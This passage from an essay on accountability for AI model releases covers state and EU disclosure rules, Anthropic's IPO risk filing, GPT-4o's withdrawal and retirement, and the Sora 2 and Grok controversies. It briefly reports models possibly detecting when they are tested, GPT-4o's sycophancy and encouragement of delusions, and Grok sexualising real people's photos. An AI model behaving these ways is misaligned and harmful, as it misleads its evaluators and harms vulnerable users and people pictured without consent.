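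A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. This is a good rule because an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was the real one.

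Only the attorney general can sue for breach of these duties, so a person who relied on a misleading system card cannot sue under this part of the act. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to achieve safety and accountability. The bill is much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

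New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets higher fines for repeated violations.

The EU relies more on reports to an authority. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a full report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report has to explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer can take up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report at once. The public gets a summary, and only so far as publishing one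 is necessary to assess or reduce the model's risks.

| Rule | What the public gets | What only an authority gets | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments by the time of release | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months; incident reports, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
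| Safety chapter of the EU code | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full safety framework; full report on each model, normally by the time of release | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU probably requires a developer to explain itself more thoroughly than California does. But Europeans who want to know whether a company's reasons were good have to trust that the AI Office read them carefully, while Californians can at least read a summary.

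### Scores for transparency and safety

Few people have time to read several hundred pages about each new model, so two groups publish scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, from the data a model learned from to how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney got 14 each.

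The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their safety practices. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five companies got higher than a D.

Neither index is much help in judging a particular release. IBM's 95 points show that it publishes a lot, not that its models are safe or that it made good decisions about when to release them. The Safety Index is more relevant, but its graders rely largely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a company that tests carefully and says nothing may get a worse grade than it deserves. Both indexes also come out only once or twice a year, while companies now release major models every few weeks. The scores are more useful for showing trends, such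 as the fall in the transparency average despite the promises made in Seoul.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic took on another set of disclosure duties when it became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. To sell shares to the public, an American company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, its finances and the risks to both. Once its shares are trading, it must file quarterly and annual reports.

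Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing contained an important false statement or misleading omission, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For a company that investors were expected to value at more than $1 trillion, such a lawsuit is a far more serious threat than a $1 million fine under SB 53. A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

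The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a company's prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. SEC staff may question a filing and ask for more detail, but they do not check whether a model is safe.

Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, 93 of which deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the abilities it should restrict.

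Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found a similar admission in a September draft. Anthropic wrote that models may be aware of being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that some unexpected abilities may come to light only after a release has led to a serious incident. A developer can therefore publish a reassuring system card that reports its test results honestly and still be wrong about the model.

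Lawyers have good reason to put such warnings in a prospectus, because investors who have read about a risk will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them. The length of the section is therefore weak evidence of candour. Thezvi, who read the full filing, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling Anthropic's models as fairly ordinary.

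The draft also left out how much Anthropic spends on safety research, a figure that would have helped the public and investors. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence of how much it usually devotes to safety.

A prospectus describes harm to the world mainly as a cause of harm to the company. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to accidents, regulation or reputational damage that "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Prospectuses describe harm this way because securities law requires companies to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would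 consider important. A company might not have to disclose a danger that would affect only other people and never lead to lost customers or lawsuits.

When investors sue over a misleading prospectus, their damages depend on how much they lost on their shares, regardless of how many other people the model harmed. SB 53, by contrast, expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage that can make a risk catastrophic.

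Investors may want a model released when a cautious public would want it held back. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if Anthropic held a model back while OpenAI launched a stronger one, analysts could decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe. The founders' votes prevent such investors from outvoting them, but don't protect them from a falling share price.

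Investors can also sell their shares if they dislike the risk, or balance them with other investments, whereas a person whose hospital is hit by a cyberattack has no such choice. Even the share price reflects little of the worst case. Thezvi compared Anthropic's stock with its bonds and remarked that both would perform identically if the company killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility.

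## How users, campaigners and legislators press on a release

Most people affected by a release own no shares in the company and have never met anyone who works there. They can complain in public, stop paying, sue or write to a legislator, and companies occasionally ask for their opinion. In late 2025 and early 2026, outsiders got OpenAI and xAI to change the terms on which they offered three products, usually within days. The speed of these changes is weak evidence that anyone could have forced the companies to make them.

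| Case | What people demanded | First response | What changed | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users wanted a withdrawn model back | About a day | OpenAI restored it for paying users | No one; users could only cancel |
| GPT-4o, early 2026 | Users wanted to keep the model | No reversal | OpenAI retired it on the date it had announced | No one; users could only cancel |
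| Sora 2, copyright | Film studios wanted OpenAI to prevent infringement | Three days after launch | OpenAI promised rights holders more control | Courts, under copyright law |
| Sora 2, likeness | An actor, his union and a family objected to imitations | Under three weeks after launch | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused some depictions | Courts, in some cases |
| Grok's image editing | Victims and ministers wanted an end to sexualised pictures of real people | One to two weeks | X restricted the feature, then blocked such edits | Regulators and courts |

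### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. As soon as an account got GPT-5, its old conversations reopened in the new model. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept it.

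Users were furious that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that others announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and watch how many people used it. By 12 August every paying user had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

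OpenAI could respond quickly because it was still running GPT-4o for its API customers and many of the people complaining were subscribers. Free ChatGPT users did not get the model back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than those that did not, at 28 percent against 15 percent. The share was 52 percent among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of them.

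Lai concludes that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The data don't fully support this conclusion, since someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is probably already thinking about rights. But Lai's practical advice, to let people keep an old model for a while or otherwise ease the transition, is sensible even if the theory is wrong.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users, so nobody could tell from the protest what most users wanted. OpenAI could judge this better because it could count how many people went back to GPT-4o once they had the choice.

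### The second retirement

The restored model differed slightly from the one users had lost. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In an October livestream, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now.

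On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is short for "plenty of notice". More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which called for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast, the host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. This time OpenAI kept to its date. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everybody else, according to an OpenAI help page.

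OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o mainly because it had built what people liked about the model into newer ones, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because free users could not choose it and subscribers had to find it in a submenu for every new chat.

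OpenAI's notice did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o partly because it had found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. The report, also published by To Vima, says officials gave this reason in internal meetings. The omission matters because anyone who knew the reason could fairly ask why OpenAI had sold access to the model for another six months after first withdrawing it.

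Families of people who had come to harm were raising much the same question in court. Within weeks of GPT-4o's return, the Raine family sued OpenAI over Adam Raine's death by suicide. ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, about six times as often as he had (Fortune, 2025). In November, seven more lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). By early February, a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 cases.

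Lawyers for the plaintiffs credit the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to retire the model. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the company faced a growing number of cases about a product that few people still used. Of the forums involved here, only a court could make OpenAI answer questions and pay damages for its mistakes. But the allegations were still unproven when OpenAI retired the model, and courts award damages for a release long after the harm has occurred.

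### What the protesters wanted and whom the model harmed

A larger study suggests that many protesters wanted an explanation at least as much as they wanted GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent asked OpenAI to disclose or explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, while 42 percent asked it to restore or keep the model. Only about 1 percent asked for compensation or another remedy for users' losses.

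If these figures are right, the protesters were asking for accountability in roughly Bovens's sense, and some of their complaints were reasonable whatever one thinks of GPT-4o. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had written in November that he hoped the model "dies soon", which is unlikely to have improved their trust in the company. But all the posts came from 6,270 accounts, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted them into categories. Wu had so far checked only the sorting of users' reasons, using one human coder on 200 posts. Nobody had checked the sorting of demands, so the small lead for explanation over access may not be real.

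A more hostile interpretation is that GPT-4o's emotional effect on users led them to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. This is a real danger, but a company could use the argument to dismiss almost any complaint from people who like its products. In Wu's sample, posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o often cited users' rights or the lack of an adequate replacement, and those arguments don't depend on affection for a chatbot. OpenAI could have met the demands for longer notice and a fuller explanation and still retired the model.

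Some people had powerful reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. But the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said most involved GPT-4o. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year and would probably have appeared in most cases anyway.

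In at least one of the consolidated lawsuits, a ChatGPT user had killed somebody else. Such a victim may never have used ChatGPT, and so would have no subscription to cancel in protest. Other people harmed by a model may be unable to complain because they are in a mental-health crisis or have died. A company that judges public opinion by the volume of complaints will therefore give too much weight to people who benefit from the model, who are easy to find on the platforms where they discuss it.

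The most committed users may also ask for things that would make mistakes impossible to correct. Wu counted 976 posts in which users asked for GPT-4o to be preserved long-term or made available for independent use, in some cases through open weights.

AI companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they make it available to more people. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from democratic governance, in which the public influences how companies develop, use and share AI. Popular demand for access is therefore different from public control, since a public with that influence might choose to restrict a model. The paper gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which mainly pharmaceutical researchers need but others could use to design toxins. Researchers could use it under controlled conditions, and everyone could still have the medicines.

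### Rights holders and Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video, on 30 September 2025, along with an invitation-only app for scrolling through short AI-generated clips. At first, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in these clips. Three days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, under a system closer to opting in.

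Film studios had already sued other companies over AI-generated images and video. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, insisted that OpenAI was responsible for preventing infringement. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said that many of the videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits", according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). A studio that wins such a case can obtain damages and an order to stop, while GPT-4o's users had no comparable threat to make.

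Altman presented the change as a lesson from watching people use the product. But he also wrote that OpenAI had "spent a lot of time discussing this before launch", in a post quoted in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*. OpenAI may well have learned something about how people used famous characters, but it almost certainly knew already that studios object to the unlicensed use of their property. It launched with the rule that suited it best, and the reaction then made that rule too hard to keep.

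The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) suggests that OpenAI planned the whole sequence for publicity. Critics made a similar claim about GPT-2 in 2019. This is hard to prove, but the order of events suited OpenAI because users could make clips of well-known characters while the app was new, and the company then got credit for listening.

The dispute over people's faces and voices began differently, because OpenAI's policy already required their consent. The safeguards failed, and some clips imitated the actor Bryan Cranston, who alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections. According to NPR (2025), the opt-in policy covers everyone, not just performers. Cranston's complaint therefore probably also helped people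 without a union or agent.

Families had to complain themselves about videos of dead relatives. Bernice King objected to "demeaning" videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI paused depictions of him while it worked on its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported the company's statement that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. This principle is generous, but it helps only if somebody notices the videos and reaches the company, which the King estate could do much more easily than most families.

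Where a rights holder was based may also have affected how OpenAI treated it. The games site Gamereactor claimed that Sora 2 at first blocked Western characters but not Japanese ones such as those from Pokémon and Dragon Ball. The claim is probably too sweeping, because American studios also complained. If it is even partly true, OpenAI anticipated objections from the companies most likely to sue it at home and left foreign companies to object after the launch.

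These complaints changed the form of Sora 2's release, but none took it off the market. The changes mainly benefited people who could identify what OpenAI had used and prove that it was theirs.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women, and some of the pictures showed children. People could become victims without using Grok themselves, because a stranger needed only a photograph of them.

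On 9 January 2026 X limited image editing through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the feature and made the rest easier to identify, but X was now charging for it. The British government called the change insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

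In this case, people who had never used the product got it changed within weeks, while GPT-4o's most devoted users failed to save it. It helped that anyone could see the harm in the pictures, that many countries already prohibited such images, and that Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Someone who suffers because a chatbot encouraged another person's delusion has a much harder time showing what happened or finding a regulator responsible for responding.

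### Letters and inquiries from legislators

Legislators can lend their authority to complaints that a company would otherwise ignore, but the company may have no duty to respond. Google, for example, had no duty to answer the British parliamentarians' open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. An official inquiry can put more pressure on a company because it usually collects evidence over a longer period and publishes conclusions that ministers have to consider.

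The Australian inquiry into OpenAI's late disclosure of unauthorised access to a government portal concerns what the company told people and when, which is a narrower question than whether it should have released a particular model or kept it running. But the timing of disclosure affects later attempts to hold the company responsible, because legislators who learn about an incident late cannot question the company while it is still deciding what to do. An inquiry's findings would not by themselves force a company to withdraw a model; a parliament would have to pass a law or persuade a regulator to use an existing one.

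### When companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model, and trained an experimental version of Claude on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The experimental model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's version, and showed less social bias.

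This project, called Collective Constitutional AI, had at least a small effect on a product. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respect for disability rights that came from the exercise. The company chose which of the public's ideas to adopt, and participants had no way to make it adopt the others.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a similar project, called collective alignment, in which it had asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to compare possible answers to difficult questions and explain their preferences. It then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The choices mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and put off or rejected others.

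Meta has gone further in letting participants talk to each other. Its Community Forums, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, recruit representative samples, give them briefing materials and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) reports that two forums on AI chatbots and agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India. A recurring result was that people accepted various uses of chatbots as long as companies properly informed them.

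All three companies asked participants how AI should behave. No published account of these projects describes a question about whether, when or to whom to release a particular model. Participants could say that a chatbot should be honest, for instance, but not that the company should hold back a dishonest one until it was fixed. In the same month that OpenAI published its survey, it reversed a product decision in about a day because of angry posts on Reddit.

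### Deliberation and contestation

Siu, who helps to run the Stanford lab, argues that companies should make deliberation a regular part of developing products, because small groups of employees miss things and ordinary people can judge difficult trade-offs if they get time and good information. Her lab organises these forums, so she has an interest in their success, but the method has a clear advantage over the GPT-4o protest. A random sample can include people who never post online or don't use the product, and the organisers ask participants to listen to each other before they decide.

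Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that consultation is enough when the company runs it. The company writes the questions, so it can leave out anything that would interfere with its business, and it decides which recommendations are practical. A general-purpose model also affects new groups as people find new uses for it, and no organiser can invite all of them in advance. An apparent consensus may hide that somebody was missing. Cohen and Suzor therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge a company's decisions as well as take part in its consultations, because the prospect of a challenge gives those in power a reason to pay attention.

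They are equally sceptical of adding up preferences, such as by testing which chatbot answers people like best. This identifies the most popular choice but may miss a threat to a minority. According to the Journal, for example, OpenAI had trained its updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers, which helped make the model both popular and sycophantic.

Cohen and Suzor argue that people can contest a company's decisions effectively only if they can organise, power inside the company is divided, and outsiders have independent sources of information. The #keep4o campaigners were well organised, but they lacked information about the harms OpenAI discussed internally and could appeal only to the executives who had made the decision. The studios that complained about Sora 2 needed less inside information because they could watch the videos, and they could also go to court.

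The GPT-4o case is also the best argument against relying on contestation. In August 2025 organised, angry users got the model back, although OpenAI had admitted days before withdrawing it that it sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Nobody consulted the families who would later sue. A panel that included both such families and devoted users might have recommended retiring the model gradually, with better support for people in distress. The most moving speaker might equally have swayed the panel, but the two groups would at least have heard each other.

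Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, object to one-off panels and to the ideal of the disinterested citizen behind them. They argue that people learn to compromise by belonging to lasting groups that have to deal with each other again, and that a panel that meets for a weekend and dissolves has no bargaining power. One of their examples is the American algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate over it at first, then had to make room for patients and donor families. It took ten years to reach a final version that most of those involved could accept.

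A company could not repeat this for each model. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days between launch and retirement, and many models now last less time. A permanent group of users, affected families and other outsiders could follow one company across many releases, and its members would have time to learn how the technology works. Cohen and Suzor point out that participation is expensive and that companies wanting more of it would probably have to pay for it. A group that depended on OpenAI for its budget would face the same problem as an evaluator that depends on OpenAI for access.

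Such a group would also have to represent people in other countries, whom most of these channels serve badly. Anthropic asked only Americans about a model it sells in many countries. A user in Brazil can post under a hashtag, but would find it much harder to sue in California or get an answer from a company in San Francisco. Indonesia and Malaysia got X's attention in January by blocking Grok, a step only governments can take.

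## When information changes a decision: conditions and evidence

X restricted Grok's image editing within weeks of the first complaints, while the British parliamentarians who wrote to Google got little more than the names of a few testers. Both companies understood what their critics wanted, but X faced a regulator that could fine it heavily, and the parliamentarians had no power to penalize Google.

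Information about a model is likely to change a release decision when six conditions hold. A developer may change its decision without several of them, as OpenAI did in response to angry GPT-4o users, but the result then depends mostly on what suits the developer.

### The six conditions

Outsiders need a standard for judging the decision, and the developer must not be able to rewrite it alone. Anthropic broke none of its own rules over the ASL-4 safety level, because it had dropped its original promise before the promise fell due. Obsolete asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny". Developers have to revise their standards, because a threshold written in 2023 can be useless for a model built in 2026. But they could be required to get someone else's consent, as OpenAI must to end its memorandum with California's attorney general.

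The information also has to arrive early enough before the release for the company to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came too late. A late finding may still lead a company to withdraw a hosted model or improve the next one.

A forum must understand the information it receives. Judges and trustees need to know what a test of hacking ability leaves out and what to ask next, though they don't need to repeat the test themselves. Without that knowledge, they will tend to accept the developer's own summary. They can rely on outside experts, as the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit will when it reads Transluce's full report.

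The forum and its advisers should not depend on the developer for their income, access or seats. This independence is hard to combine with expertise, because most people who know the latest models well work, used to work or hope to work for the companies that make them.

The developer must have a duty to answer questions. Otherwise, it can answer the easy ones and wait for the press to lose interest in the rest.

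The consequence also has to be large enough to affect the developer's decision. Anthropic's stock market value was around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would be less than a millionth of that value. A fine tied to turnover, as in the EU, at least grows with the company. A forum that can stop the release can impose a stronger consequence still, because it takes away the gain that tempted the developer.

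Bovens's definition of accountability already includes the duty to answer and the possibility of consequences. The other conditions determine whether a forum can use them sensibly and in time.

### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a developer cares only about its own gain and knows of a problem in a finished model. It releases the model anyway if

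G > d × r × s

Here G is what the developer gains by releasing now instead of after fixing the problem, d is the chance that the problem becomes known, r is the chance that a forum then acts, and s is what the developer loses if the forum acts. The right-hand side is the developer's expected loss. The numbers below are illustrative and could stand for millions of dollars.

| Situation | G | d | r | s | Expected loss | Decision |
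|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | Release |
| Much better disclosure | 200 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 180 | Release |
| A forum readier to act | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 | Hold back |
| The readier forum, with a rival about to launch | 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 | Release |
| The original forum, with a rule that also binds rivals | 80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | Hold back |

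Nearly doubling the chance of exposure does not stop the release. Even certain exposure would only raise the expected loss to 200, which equals the gain. In general, disclosure alone cannot stop a release unless r × s is larger than G. Sanctions alone can also fail, because even a harsh regulator doesn't worry a company that is sure it can keep its problem secret.

From the starting point, raising d by ten percentage points adds 20 to the expected loss, while raising r by ten points adds 50. Reformers therefore gain most by raising whichever probability is lower. For models on sale in California, this is probably r, because large developers now have to publish a fair amount and the state can do little in response. For models that a company uses only internally, it is more likely d, because the public hears almost nothing about them.

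Most of the six conditions affect r. A forum is more likely to act if it can point to a standard the developer broke, understands the evidence, owes the developer nothing, and has heard the developer's answer.

Competition raises G. Wang and Soni report that some analysts doubt any leading developer would slow down if this risked giving rivals an advantage, because valuations can change with each release. With a rival about to launch, the developer might lose 300 by waiting instead of 200, and the forum that would have stopped the release at 200 is no longer enough. A rule that also holds back the rival lowers G, because the developer loses fewer customers by waiting, and then even the weak forum in the first row is enough. So a company that calls for regulation of all developers but won't slow down alone isn't necessarily hypocritical.

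Irreversibility is harder to include in the formula, because s measures the developer's loss, which may be much smaller than the public's. If a regulator orders a company to switch off a hosted model, s includes the company's lost future sales. An open-weight model can't be switched off after release, so its developer doesn't face that loss. The developer's expected loss may therefore be lowest for the releases whose damage is hardest to undo. The formula also ignores the value of waiting, which keeps open the option of releasing later.

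Most developers also care about safety to some degree. If c is the value a developer places on sparing other people the expected harm, the developer releases the model only if G exceeds d × r × s + c. At the starting point, any c above 100 is enough to prevent release without a stronger forum. Outsiders who see only the delay cannot tell whether it came from fear of consequences or concern for others.

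Concern for safety can also be a reason to release a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic's good practices spread to its competitors, and more strongly when Anthropic is ahead. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A developer that believes in this "Race to the Top" may see a prompt launch as a contribution to safety. Such a developer has a negative c in the formula, and might release a model that a purely selfish company would hold back.

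The formula treats d, r and s as fixed, but a developer can change them by hiding evidence, lobbying its regulator or insuring itself against lawsuits. A regulator may be reluctant to impose a huge penalty, so raising s can lower r. The executive who decides may bear little of the company's loss, or may have left by the time a court rules. Nobody knows the probabilities, and people in a hurry to launch will probably underestimate them.

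The formula also leaves out persuasion, though Dryzek and colleagues would say that people who have to explain themselves sometimes change their minds. It assumes that the problem is real, so it doesn't count the loss of useful models when a forum stops releases over false alarms.

### What disclosure has achieved elsewhere

Research on other kinds of disclosure supports the formula's main lesson. Jonathan Fox, a political scientist who studies accountability in development programmes, argued in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007) that if transparency works through shame, it will have little effect on the shameless. He calls transparency "opaque" when an institution publishes information that doesn't reveal how it actually behaves, and "clear" when people can see who was responsible for what and how well they did it. By these definitions, most system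 cards are reasonably clear about the model but opaque about the decision to release it.

Fox argues that clear transparency can make an institution answer for itself, which he calls "soft" accountability, but that "hard" accountability also needs sanctions. His *Social Accountability* (2015) reviewed 25 quantitative evaluations of projects that gave citizens information about public services or a say in running them. The results were mixed. Projects that handed out information and hoped people would act on it often achieved little. Those that also helped people organise and involved officials able to respond did better.

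Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, supports the same conclusion. Normally the government audited about 4 percent of such projects. When it told villages that an audit was certain, the share of money that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending had little effect on average. An audit makes both discovery and punishment more likely, so the experiment can't separate d from r, but it suggests that higher attendance at meetings is a poor substitute for either.

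Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful about disclosure on its own. In *Full Disclosure* (2007) they compared eighteen policies that required organisations to publish specific facts, such as the ingredients of food or the chemicals a factory releases. They found that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in a choice they are already making and the organisation notices and responds to those choices. Many of the policies failed because the information was incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it was for.

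The best-known example of a disclosure policy credited with success is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1998, but it is uncertain whether it made people healthier. Diners can avoid restaurants with poor grades, which gives owners a reason to clean their kitchens. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found a similar fall in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the reform had made the later figures look good by comparison.

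A business choosing between two AI models is a little like a diner choosing a restaurant. It can compare the models' system cards and buy the safer one, if it cares about the kind of safety the cards describe. A woman whose photograph somebody feeds into Grok didn't choose the model. Publishing more about it gives her no decision to make, so somebody else has to act on the information for her.

### The Gender Shades audits

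Publicity alone has nevertheless changed AI products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but as many as 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company its results before publishing them.

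Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then examined whether this had helped. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same photographs through the three programs again in August 2018. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
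| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved within months, most of all for the group their programs had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, performed about as badly as the other three had at first. Public embarrassment probably caused the improvement, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't show that unnamed companies had failed to improve over the same period. The named companies may also have improved mainly on photographs like those in the test.

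Several conditions were unusually favourable. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote the standard themselves, and they could test the programs without the companies' help because anyone could pay to use them. A journalist could understand the result in one sentence. Most importantly, the companies could fix the fault by training on more varied pictures, which also gave them a better product to sell. In the formula's terms, they had little to gain from leaving the fault alone, so even a modest loss of reputation was enough to make them fix it.

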